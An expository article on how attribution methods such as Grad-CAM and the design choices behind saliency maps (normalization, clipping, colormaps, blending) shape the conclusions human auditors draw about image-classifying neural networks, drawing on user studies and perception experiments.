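# How Visualization Design Shapes What Human Auditors Conclude About Neural Networks

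## How a network's internal numbers become a picture that someone judges

A neural network is a computer program that uses a long chain of arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "nurse". The network learns the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, from training examples. Nobody sets them by hand, so people have to examine the trained network to find out whether it works as it should. Anyone who does this is an auditor, including a developer hunting for a bug or a radiologist deciding how far to trust a program that reads scans.

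Auditors usually want to know whether a network relies on the right evidence, will fail on unfamiliar cases, or has a hidden fault, and a test score leaves these questions open. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. The researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 photographs for each from an image search engine. It did well on more pictures from the same source but reached only 82 percent at test time. Visualizations of the image regions behind its answers highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women, and the network had learned to use gender as a shortcut. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training photographs, it got 90 percent right on a more balanced test.

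Reading the weights would not have revealed this. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) describes an image classifier in which a single layer has 4096 × (256 × 14 × 14) weights, or about 205 million unlabeled numbers.

### Attribution scores and saliency maps

An attribution score is a number that a particular method assigns to one part of the input (a pixel, a region, a word) to estimate how much it contributed to the output. A saliency map is a picture of all the scores for one image. People also call it a heatmap when it uses graded colors, and an overlay when it is semi-transparent and placed over the original image.

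*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) derives attribution scores by starting with a linear model, where the score for a class is S = w·I + b. Each pixel of the image I has its own weight in w, and the size of that weight is the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of S with respect to the pixels. A pixel's attribution score is the absolute value of its derivative or, for a color image, the largest absolute value across the three color channels.

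These scores indicate only which pixels need the smallest change to move the class score the most. An auditor who takes the bright pixels to be "what the network used" is inferring more than the calculation shows.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is the most common method in user studies of saliency maps. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found Grad-CAM in 57.4 percent of them; the next most common method appeared in 20.6 percent. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record where each filter responds. The record for each filter is a coarse grid of numbers called an activation map.

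1. Put the image through the network and note the raw score y for the class of interest, say "nurse".
2. Take the activation maps A₁, A₂, … of the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, an older classifier common in this research, each is a grid of 14 by 14 cells.
3. For every cell, calculate the gradient ∂y/∂A, which is how fast y would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
4. Average the gradients over all cells of a map. This gives one weight per map, αₖ.
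5. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).
6. Enlarge the grid L to the size of the photograph, rescale its values, color them and lay them over the image.

On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of the grid represents a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The soft contours an auditor sees come from the enlargement in step 6. Step 5 discards everything that counted against the class, so Grad-CAM cannot show negative evidence, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out. A region without color may have been irrelevant, or it may have lowered the score.

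### Three places where a conclusion can go wrong

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) distinguishes the content of an explanation, the way a designer draws it, and the way a person perceives it. Errors fall into roughly the same categories. The scores may misrepresent the network, the drawing may distort the scores, or the reader may infer more than the picture supports.

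**Unfaithful scores.** Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the network actually computes. Grad-CAM can be unfaithful because it averages the gradients in step 4. Suppose an activation map has four cells, with value 3 in the top left and bottom right corners and 0 elsewhere. The rest of the network uses only the top left cell, so the gradient is 4 there and 0 in the other three cells. The average gradient is 1, and Grad-CAM gives both corners a score of 3, even though the network doesn't use the bottom right one. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed multiplying each cell's activation by its own gradient, which in this example gives 12 for the top left corner and 0 for the bottom right.

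Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that the problem also occurs in a realistic network. They cut connections in a VGG-like classifier so that nothing in the bottom 54 pixel rows, 24 percent of the image, could affect its output. The network still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0 percent of validation images, compared with 90.4 percent without the cut. The researchers then made 200 pictures with one animal above those rows and another of the same species within them, so any highlight on the second animal was an error. For Grad-CAM, the part of the map inside those rows had about 22 percent of the magnitude (the square root of the summed squares) of the whole map. Six related methods also highlighted the rows. HiResCAM, the cell-by-cell method, did not, but it left 61 percent of the image blank, much more than the 24 percent that could not affect the output.

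The 22 percent comes from a network with a deliberate cut, so it doesn't estimate Grad-CAM's error on ordinary networks. Grad-CAM does better on other tests. It passes the faithfulness test in *AttributionLab* as long as only positive evidence counts. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans, by removing the most highlighted patches first and tracking how quickly the network's confidence fell. Lower scores mean a more faithful map. When the patches were removed from the network's computation altogether, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, HiResCAM 0.417 and a random order 0.512. When the patches were painted black instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and the random order 0.355, which is nearly the same. The network was a transformer, an architecture that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM was originally designed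 for, and it was right only 57 percent of the time. Still, the result makes it hard to call any method faithful without specifying the network and the test.

Looking at the map does not show whether it is faithful either. In a malignant case from Poolpol and colleagues, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their scores on the removal test differed widely. Conversely, if a network relies on something that merely accompanies the disease, a faithful map will highlight that and look wrong to a clinician, even though it would be the most useful map for an auditor.

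People judge the finished picture and almost never the 14-by-14 grid of scores behind it. Identical scores can look like different findings depending on how they are normalized (rescaled to a fixed range) and which colormap (the rule that turns each number into a color) is used.

Zhao and colleagues divide the judgment into three stages, using a photograph of a beagle on grass as an example. A person first perceives the dog's head and legs in the photograph and the colored regions of the map. The person then compares the two, checking whether the color covers the dog and little else. Finally, the person draws a conclusion about the network, for instance that it will answer "beagle".

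Each stage can fail separately. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into perception, comprehension and interpretation, and adds that it depends on the reader's background. Someone who does not know which end of the color scale means "important" may perceive every region correctly and still compare the wrong ones. The last stage can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. For example, the map may cover the dog acceptably, and the person may conclude that the network answered "beagle" when it answered "grass".

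Why would people make that last leap? Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that readers expect a network to decide as they would themselves, and then compare its map with the one they would have drawn. In their formula, the belief that the network chose class c for image x, after seeing map e, is

P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) · p(e | c, x).

The first factor is what a person believes about the network's answer before seeing any map. The second is larger the more closely the map resembles the regions that people themselves would mark as the reason for answering c. The researchers tested this by having people predict which of two labels a network had given to each of 89 images. Without a map, participants expected the correct label 73 percent of the time. The network had labeled only 30 of the 89 correctly, because the researchers had picked mostly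 failures, which participants could not have known. Another group drew the regions they considered important. The formula used the initial expectations and the drawings to predict how people would answer once they saw the maps. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's answers across images, and it did worse when the researchers left the map out of it.

If the theory is right, a map that highlights the object a person would have pointed to will reassure that person, whether or not the map is faithful to the network. Müller notes that maps show where a network draws its information from but not what it does with it, which leaves readers to infer the rest. A highlight on a nurse's face could mean that the network relies on gender, age or a surgical cap. In the doctor and nurse case, Selvaraju and colleagues knew from evidence besides the maps that the network was mislabeling female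 doctors and male nurses and that the training photographs were unbalanced.

### Measuring the judgment

To find out whether a display helps, researchers need to score what people conclude from it. The most common measure is accuracy, the share of judgments that are right. Müller found that 77.9 percent of the 68 studies used it. What counts as right depends on the task. In about 40 percent of the studies, people answered a question about the image, such as which bird it shows. In 54 percent, the question was about the network: what label it will give, whether that label will be correct, or whether the network relies on an artifact in the data. Researchers can score these answers only if they know the truth about the network, and in almost a quarter of the studies they had deliberately tampered with the model or the data. A planted fault is a defect that researchers build in so that they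 know what an auditor should find.

Other studies report agreement, the share of the network's outputs that people accept. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that agreement alone is a poor measure of good judgment because it does not distinguish between accepting correct and incorrect advice. Someone who accepts every output has perfect agreement but catches no errors. Studies can fix this by reporting separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this split as common in past research. Accepting wrong outputs is called overreliance, and rejecting correct ones is called underreliance.

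In a made-up example of how far the measures can diverge, people judge 200 predictions, 100 correct and 100 wrong, first without a heatmap and then with one.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Agreement | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Right judgments | 60 + 60 = 120 | 80 + 40 = 120 |
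| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |

The heatmap raises agreement with the model's predictions by 20 points but leaves accuracy unchanged. People accept more predictions without getting any better at telling correct ones from wrong ones, and the number of wrong predictions they accept rises from 40 to 60. Reporting only agreement would make this look like a success, while reporting only accuracy would show no effect.

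Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the four acceptance rates stay the same, but 190 of the 200 predictions are correct and 10 are wrong, which is closer to a network that mostly works. The heatmap then raises people's accuracy from 60 to 78 percent, but they catch only 4 of the 10 errors, compared with 6 without it. This makes the heatmap harmful in an audit, whose purpose is to find errors.

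A person who accepts a network's output may already have held the same opinion. Many experiments therefore ask people for their own answer before showing them the network's, as 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) then counts acceptance only in cases where the person's first answer differed from the network's recommendation. The resulting rate is not comparable with an acceptance rate that includes every case.

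Confidence, finally, is how sure people say they are, and calibration is how well that matches their accuracy. When well-calibrated people are 80 percent confident, they are right 80 percent of the time. Overconfident people are surer than their accuracy warrants. In the study by Labarta and colleagues, 455 people answered questions about heatmaps with a mean accuracy of 51 percent and a mean confidence of 73 percent, a gap of about 22 points if one reads their ratings as probabilities. A display can create such a gap by raising confidence without changing any answers. If people in the example above had been 60 percent confident without the heatmap and 75 percent confident with it, they would have gone from well calibrated on average to overconfident by 15 points.

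## Calculations: how rendering choices change the picture while the scores stay fixed

Attribution scores go through up to nine ordinary image-processing steps before an auditor sees them as a picture. A designer may keep or drop the signs of the scores, merge color channels, smooth, enlarge, normalize, clip, threshold, color and blend. Few displays use all nine steps, and the order varies. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) called the mapping from scores to colors "surprisingly nuanced" and noted that it can strongly affect the impression a map leaves. Anyone who has the scores can calculate each step's effect on them without running the network again.

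### Getting to one number per pixel

Many attribution methods produce both positive and negative scores. The designer can give the two signs different colors or take absolute values, in which case +0.4 and −0.4 look the same. Smilkov and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the images. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient is evidence for the digit. For ordinary photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest this may be because a white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background has a negative one, although both are evidence for "ball". Taking absolute values removes this effect of the background, but it also removes the difference between evidence for and against a class.

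Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* that negative scores often sit next to positive ones, on the other side of the same edge, and add only clutter. Occasionally, a whole object has negative scores because it counts against the predicted class, and an auditor would want to see that. Since nobody knows in advance which case applies, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative scores only if they turn out to be mostly redundant.

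Simonyan and colleagues reduced each pixel's three color-channel scores to one number by keeping the largest absolute value, but other designers take the average. Suppose one pixel has the scores 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, and another has 0.2 in all three channels. Keeping the largest absolute value gives 0.6 and 0.2, so the first pixel looks more important. Averaging gives 0 and 0.2, so the first pixel disappears from the picture.

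Smoothing can mean two different things. A designer can blur the finished map, which changes only the drawing. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, instead adds random noise to the photograph n times, calculates a map M for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise).

This produces new scores, so strictly speaking it is a different attribution method. The result looks cleaner. Smilkov and colleagues chose their settings by eye, preferring noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values and seeing little gain beyond 50 copies. They acknowledged that the speckle in an unsmoothed map might reflect how the network really classifies, in which case smoothing would hide that information.

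How a map is enlarged matters when a method scores a coarse grid. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland, 2019) takes maps from five stages of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and enlarges them with bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the coarsest grid is 7 by 7, so 49 scores have to fill 50,176 pixels. If one cell scores 0 and its neighbor 1, the pixel halfway between them gets 0.5, a value that neither cell has. Copying each score to every pixel of its cell would instead give 49 flat squares, making the coarseness of the grid obvious.

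### Putting the numbers on a scale

Most displays normalize the scores of each image separately with the min-max formula, where s is the score of pixel i:

nᵢ = (sᵢ − s_min) / (s_max − s_min).

The lowest score in the image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, however far apart they were. For example, two models might each score the four regions of an image, with each model's scores adding up to 1. Model A relies mainly on one region, while Model B weights all four almost equally.

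| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.253, 0.250, 0.249, 0.248 |
| Min-max, per image | 1, 0.56, 0.22, 0 | 1, 0.40, 0.20, 0 |
| Normal curve, per image | 0.93, 0.62, 0.28, 0.12 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.30, 0.14 |
| Shared scale from 0 to 0.5 | 1, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

After min-max normalization, the two maps look alike. In model B's map, a difference of 0.005 fills the entire color range, and a region that holds almost a quarter of the total gets the color for zero. On the shared scale, model A's map still ranges from strong to faint color, while model B's is nearly uniform.

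The third row of the table uses the normalization of Mundhenk and colleagues, who replace each score with its position on a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with that map's mean and standard deviation. It doesn't separate the models either, because it too adapts to each map.

Min-max normalization also moves the zero point. Scores of −0.2, 0 and 0.8 become 0, 0.2 and 1. A pixel with no effect now has some color, and the strongest evidence against the class looks like the least important part of the image. Dividing every score by the largest absolute value would keep zero at zero.

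None of these rescalings changes the pixels' order of importance. As Mundhenk and colleagues point out, a mask of the most important 10 percent stays the same. Removal tests of faithfulness use only this order, so they give the same result for every row of the table, even though the colors are obviously different to anyone looking at them.

A shared scale has its own problems. It requires scores in comparable units, and a few extreme scores can leave everything else dark. Designers deal with extreme scores by clipping. Zhao and colleagues write the operation as a function of a score t with a lower limit p₀ and an upper limit p₁:

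- c(t) = 0 if t ≤ p₀
- c(t) = (t − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀) if p₀ < t ≤ p₁
- c(t) = 1 if t > p₁

Sundararajan and colleagues measured the effect of clipping attribution scores for a photograph of a fireboat. The 500 pixels with the highest scores held only 7.7 percent of the total attribution, yet a plain linear display showed little besides those pixels. To cover 75 percent of the total, a display would have to include pixels with scores as low as one twenty-fifth of the maximum. On a brightness scale that ends at 255, a pixel with that score gets about 10, which looks black. Clipping the scores at the 99th percentile lowered the maximum to five times that pixel's score, so the pixel got about 50, which is visible. Clipping also made the top 1 percent of pixels look the same.

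The pattern in the fireboat image held more broadly. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, a display had to show around 150,000 of a million pixels to cover 80 percent of the total attribution. Smilkov and colleagues also clip at the 99th percentile and warn that without clipping, a map may come out almost entirely black.

When p₀ equals p₁, the middle line of the function no longer applies and every pixel is either on or off, which is called thresholding. With a threshold of 0.5 on the min-max values in the table, the mask covers two regions for model A and one for model B. With a threshold of 0.3, it covers the same two regions for both models.

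### Color and blending

JET, a widely used rainbow colormap, runs from blue for 0 to red for 1, so a JET overlay tints even the lowest-scoring regions blue. Mundhenk and colleagues also draw maps in which hue shows which part of the network responded, from violet for early layers to red for late ones, and brightness shows importance. Red in these maps therefore marks late layers rather than high importance, as it would in a JET overlay.

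The last step lays the colored map over the photograph. With C for the map's color, I for the photograph and α for the opacity of the map, the displayed color is

D = αC + (1 − α)I.

At α = 0.5, pure red turns pink over a white pixel and dark red over a black one, so two pixels with the same score get different colors. The meaning of α also varies. Some code multiplies the photograph by α and the map by 1 − α. Mundhenk and colleagues describe one overlay as a blend with a grayscale photograph "at 25%", which could refer to either layer.

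### One published function, choice by choice

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, compared attribution methods on small photographs, chest X-rays and retina scans. They published the function that drew their overlays, which makes it possible to count the choices:

1. Rescale all scores of the image with min-max normalization.
2. Average the three color channels.
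3. Separate the pixels above 0.75 of the maximum from the rest.
4. Blur the high pixels, but not the rest, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels.
5. Rescale the high part with min-max normalization.
6. Rescale the rest in the same way.
7. Add the two parts, with weights of 0.8 for the high part and 0.2 for the rest.
8. Color the result with JET.
9. Blend it half and half with the photograph.

Users can adjust four numbers (0.75, 10, 0.2 and the opacity of 0.5), and the code fixes the other five steps, which makes nine choices. Two more choices are easy to overlook. The function never takes absolute values, so the most negative score becomes 0 in step 1, and it blurs only one of the two parts.

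Repeated rescaling makes models A and B, which were already hard to tell apart after a single normalization, practically identical. After steps 1 to 7 without the blur, A's regions get 0.80, 0.20, 0.08 and 0, and B's get 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 and 0. The blur's effect depends on image size. A ten-pixel blur is modest on a chest X-ray of 256 by 224 pixels, but it would smear a highlight across most of a 32 by 32 photograph.

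For their pictures of handwritten digits, Bordt and colleagues used a different function, which colors positive scores red and negative ones blue, clips the extremes, and puts the maps being compared on a common scale. They describe trimming the largest 0.005 percent of values, but the default in the code is 0.5 percent. The function pools three maps of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, so 0.005 percent is less than one value and 0.5 percent is about 15. Someone who redrew the maps from the description alone would get different pictures. These choices affect the paper's side-by-side visual comparisons of methods, but not its main measurements, which are numerical.

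### The dispute over randomized networks

The choice about signs was central to a dispute in 2018. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights produce explanations much like those of trained networks, both visually and numerically. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same for both networks cannot show what the trained one learned.

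Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied in June on behalf of one method, integrated gradients, which Taly and Sundararajan had helped to invent. It compares the image x with a baseline image x′, usually a black one, and gives pixel i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da,

where F is the network's output for the class. In words, it multiplies the pixel's difference from the baseline by the average gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the image. A pixel that is black in both images therefore scores exactly zero in any network, trained or random. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black.

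Adebayo and colleagues had taken absolute values and then compared maps by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order. Pixels that are zero in both maps raise this correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 after half of the positions are set to zero in both. The maps multiply gradients by pixel brightness, so black pixels are zero in both. Sundararajan and Taly recalculated the comparison on 50 digits. With absolute values and all pixels, the correlation between maps from the trained and randomized networks was close to 1. Without the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4. Multiplying random maps by the same pixel brightness produces a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining correlation was not a sign that the maps were insensitive to the randomization. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell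 to 0.

They also redrew the maps with separate colors for positive and negative scores, and parts of the digit 8 flipped from positive to negative as they randomized the network. Integrated gradients add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. This total shrank toward zero as the network lost what it had learned, but min-max scaling still hid the change in their redrawn maps.

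In October the original group, with two more authors, addressed the objection in a longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported results with and without signs. They randomized the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output layers down, and redrew the map of a bird at each stage. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not change at all, nor did those from its combination with Grad-CAM. For integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, as the reply had argued, but the shape of the bird remained visible after several stages.

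In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorize shuffled labels. These networks got more than 95 percent of their training examples right but could only guess on new ones. Their integrated-gradients maps still showed the digit clearly, and the researchers thought an analyst might well take them for legitimate explanations. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, also produced pictures very similar to some of the maps.

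By then the two groups hardly disagreed about the numbers for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Taly blamed the way the maps were drawn, and Adebayo and colleagues blamed reliance on visual inspection. Neither group ran an experiment with viewers. Sundararajan and Taly said more work was needed on how viewers interpret the difference between the maps, while Adebayo and colleagues asserted in a footnote that the properties lost in normalization would not affect how people perceive the pictures. So the evidence, like the example of models A and B, shows that pictures can differ when their scores agree, and can look the same when their scores differ, but not that the pictures mislead anyone. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) treat saliency maps as a cautionary tale. They argue that a vivid picture can create a feeling of understanding whether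 or not it is faithful, and they criticize the field for running too few controlled experiments with people.

The point about signs has held up. *Sanity Checks* confirmed it, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients once the last layer was random. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accepted it too and moved the argument to the test itself. They raised two objections:

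- The test rewards noise. A map of pure random numbers changes completely when the network changes, so it gets an excellent score while explaining nothing.
- A partly randomized network still has its original early layers. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after.

When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and tracked the network's output, guided backpropagation beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, even though it performed worst in the randomization test. They concluded that the randomization test should not be used to rank methods or as the only reason to reject one.

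Researchers still use it, but mostly as a minimum check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a faithfulness metric. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic and cites its shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, although the second objection suggests it may not even be necessary when only part of the network is random.

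The test is most convincing when someone has a specific suspicion and randomizes the whole network. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared its maps, which can resemble edge drawings, with maps from fully randomized networks, which an auditor could also use as a control. The correlation over 100 images was 0.28, which rules out a mere edge detector. The sign problem can still recur. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, which for signed maps gives zero change if every score changes sign.

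### Four principles for drawing attributions

A year after the reply, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed rules for drawing attribution maps. Graphical integrity means that a feature with twice the attribution should look twice as bright, and that positive and negative scores should look different. Coverage means that a large share of the important features is visible. Morphological clarity means that the map shows clear shapes instead of speckle, and layer separation means that the viewer can see both the map and the untouched photograph. They also want a label with the class, the prediction score and the meaning of the signs.

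These principles conflict, as the researchers acknowledge. Clipping improves coverage but reduces integrity. They fill small holes and delete stray specks to make shapes clear, but a network may rely on a texture that looks like specks. For layer separation, they group neighboring highlighted pixels, keep the groups with the largest total scores and draw only their outlines.

Five ophthalmologists tested the designs. They graded retina photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and then chose between two drawings of the same scores. Two doctors judged each image. On 87 images, they preferred the plain linear display by about two to one over a clipped one, which cut off scores below the 30th and above the 95th percentile. This was contrary to the researchers' expectations. The plain display missed important features more often, but the clipped one more often highlighted irrelevant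 ones. On another 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines to the clipped display by about two to one. In 31 of the 36 cases where they did not prefer the outlines, they said the outlines had missed something.

The study measured preference, though the researchers said diagnostic accuracy would have been a better measure. The preferred map may even be the less useful one for an audit. In one retina photograph, the clipped map highlighted a notch in the image unrelated to the disease. The researchers suspected that certain grades of the disease were more common among patients photographed with some makes of camera, and that the network had learned to use the notch as a clue. A doctor who wants support for a diagnosis could reasonably call that highlight irrelevant, but an auditor is looking for this kind of shortcut. The researchers suggested letting users adjust the clipping, for instance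 with a slider.

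## Perception experiments: how people read colored maps

Weather maps, brain scans and elevation maps turn numbers into colors, just as saliency maps do. They are easier to study because researchers know the number behind every pixel and can check a reader's answer against it. They also show the data directly, without a neural network or attribution method in between. If two groups see the same numbers in different colors and answer differently, the colors are the likely reason.

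### Lightness order, uniformity and false edges

*Rainbows Revisited* (Reda and Szafir, 2020) summarizes the standard advice on colormaps for continuous data as order, continuity and perceptual uniformity. Order means people can tell which of two colors stands for the larger number without checking the legend. Continuity means the picture shows no boundary where the data have none. Perceptual uniformity means equal steps in the data look like equal steps in color.

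Designers usually create order with lightness. Anyone can sort grays from dark to light, but nothing about green makes it more or less than blue. CIELAB, a color space that approximates human vision, gives every color a lightness L\* between 0 for black and 100 for white. On a standard screen, the main colors of the JET rainbow have these values:

| Score | JET color | Lightness L\* |
|---|---|---|
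| 0 | dark blue | 13 |
| 0.125 | blue | 32 |
| 0.375 | cyan | 91 |
| 0.625 | yellow | 97 |
| 0.875 | red | 53 |
| 1 | dark red | 26 |

Lightness rises and then falls as the score increases, so the highest score looks darker than a score of 0.125. On a black-and-white printout, the most and least important regions of a heatmap would both be dark, and moderately important regions would be the brightest.

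JET is not uniform either. The score rises by 0.25 both from blue to cyan and from cyan to yellow, but lightness rises by 59 in the first step and only 6 in the second. Hue changes too, so straight-line distance in CIELAB is a fairer comparison. It is about 169 for the first step and 112 for the second.

This unevenness creates false edges. If scores rise steadily from left to right across an image, grayscale shows a smooth ramp, while JET shows stripes of blue, cyan, yellow and red with noticeable borders, especially around the yellow. The scores change no faster at those borders than anywhere else. Grad-CAM overlays are full of gradual slopes because they are enlarged from a coarse grid, so the ring where yellow turns to red around a highlight doesn't necessarily mark a boundary in the scores.

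Critics of the rainbow colormap recommend three other kinds. Single-hue maps run from a light to a dark shade of one color. Multi-hue maps such as viridis pass through several colors (dark purple, green, yellow) while getting steadily lighter. Diverging maps join two hues at a neutral midpoint, usually white. All this advice is based on how colors look. Reda and Szafir point out that researchers still know little about how the rainbow's stripes affect people's conclusions.

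### Finding diseased arteries

An experiment with medical students seems to confirm the advice. Dangerous deposits are more likely to form where blood exerts little friction on an artery wall, a condition called low shear stress. In *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, Borkin, Gajos and colleagues asked 21 students at Harvard to mark every region of low shear stress on pictures of real patients' coronary arteries. Each student saw some arteries as rotatable 3D models and others as flat diagrams, all in the same colormap, either a rainbow or a diverging map of red and black.

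Overall, the students found 77 percent of the regions in the flat diagrams and 56 percent in the 3D models. Harvard SEAS's press release *To diagnose heart disease, visualization experts recommend a simpler approach* (2011) gives rates of 39 percent for the 3D models in rainbow colors and 91 percent for the flat diagrams in red and black. The other two rates in the table follow from the paper, which reports that students with the red and black map found about 47 percent more regions in the flat diagrams and 82 percent more in the 3D models than students with the rainbow map.

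| | Rainbow | Red and black |
|---|---|---|
| 3D model | 39% | about 71% |
| Flat diagram | about 62% | 91% |

Nearly all the errors were omissions. Across all students and pictures, Borkin and colleagues counted only six marks on healthy regions. On the flat diagrams, students using the rainbow colors also finished sooner, in 47 seconds on average instead of 65, so they stopped looking while many regions were still unmarked.

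The students with the rainbow colormap found far fewer regions but were apparently no less confident that they had found them all. Students rated their confidence after each picture, and the ratings did not differ significantly between colormaps, so a supervisor reading them would not have noticed the problem. With about ten people per colormap, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in confidence.

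People's preferences were not a reliable guide to choosing a colormap either. Before the experiment, Borkin and colleagues interviewed ten doctors and researchers about eight colormaps. Nine liked the rainbow best, partly because they were used to it. Some were reluctant to give it up even after agreeing that other colormaps showed more of the structure in their data.

### Tasks at which the rainbow wins

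The rainbow colormap performed better in other experiments. In *Graphical Perception of Continuous Quantitative Maps*, Reda, Nalawade and Ansah-Koi compared nine colormaps on artificial terrain. In the first experiment, 90 people had to click on a point with a given elevation, such as 750 feet. They were most accurate with the rainbow, on both smooth and rugged terrain. In the researchers' statistical model, the rainbow reduced the typical error by roughly four-fifths compared with grayscale, and a single-hue blue reduced it by about a sixth.

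The likely reason is an illusion called simultaneous contrast. A medium gray looks lighter next to black and darker next to white, so a person matching it to the legend will pick the wrong gray. In a colormap that only gets lighter, the surroundings can push every judgment in the same direction. In a rainbow colormap, lightness and hue rise and fall along the scale, so the errors are less systematic. A person can also look for a particular color, such as "the orange just before red".

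The rainbow was less useful for recognizing patterns. In another experiment, people imagined a line between two points on the map and chose which of six elevation profiles matched it. On smooth terrain, no colormap was reliably better than grayscale. On more rugged terrain, only two colormaps, both diverging, reliably beat grayscale. The rainbow and two diverging colormaps did help people judge which of two areas was steeper, but again only on rugged terrain. Grad-CAM produces smooth maps and pixel-by-pixel gradients produce rugged ones. If these results carry over to such maps, the choice of colormap will matter more for recognizing shapes in a gradient map than in a Grad-CAM map.

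Reda and Szafir used a task closer to scientific judgment. They generated maps from mixtures of bell-shaped hills, drew random samples from them, and showed 180 participants four maps at a time. Three maps came from one mixture and the fourth from a slightly different one. Participants had to pick the odd map out, which meant distinguishing real differences from sampling noise. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

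| Type of colormap | Odd map identified |
|---|---|
| Rainbow | 69.1% |
| Multi-hue | 67.4% |
| Diverging | 66.2% |
| Single-hue | 63.3% |

The differences are small, but the ranking is nearly the opposite of what the standard advice predicts. Reda and Szafir explain the ranking with color names. They took evenly spaced colors from each colormap and added up the probabilities that people would give neighboring colors different names. The more nameable colors a map contained, the better people did. A patch that everyone calls "red" is easy to pick out, remember and compare with the red patch in the next map, while a slightly darker blue is not.

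A second experiment tested whether false edges lead people to see differences that do not exist. Half the sets contained four maps from the same mixture, and the 60 participants could answer that they saw no difference. They gave that answer correctly about 80 percent of the time, and more colorful maps did not increase false alarms. Only a diverging colormap, from blue to red, did noticeably worse, producing more false alarms than viridis.

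This is good evidence about comparing maps, but it doesn't settle whether false edges mislead people. All four maps used the same colormap, so stripes appeared in all of them and gave people little reason to single one out. Reda and Szafir warn that rainbow stripes might still mislead someone who studies a single map with nothing to compare it to, as auditors often do with saliency maps.

### How the task reconciles the results

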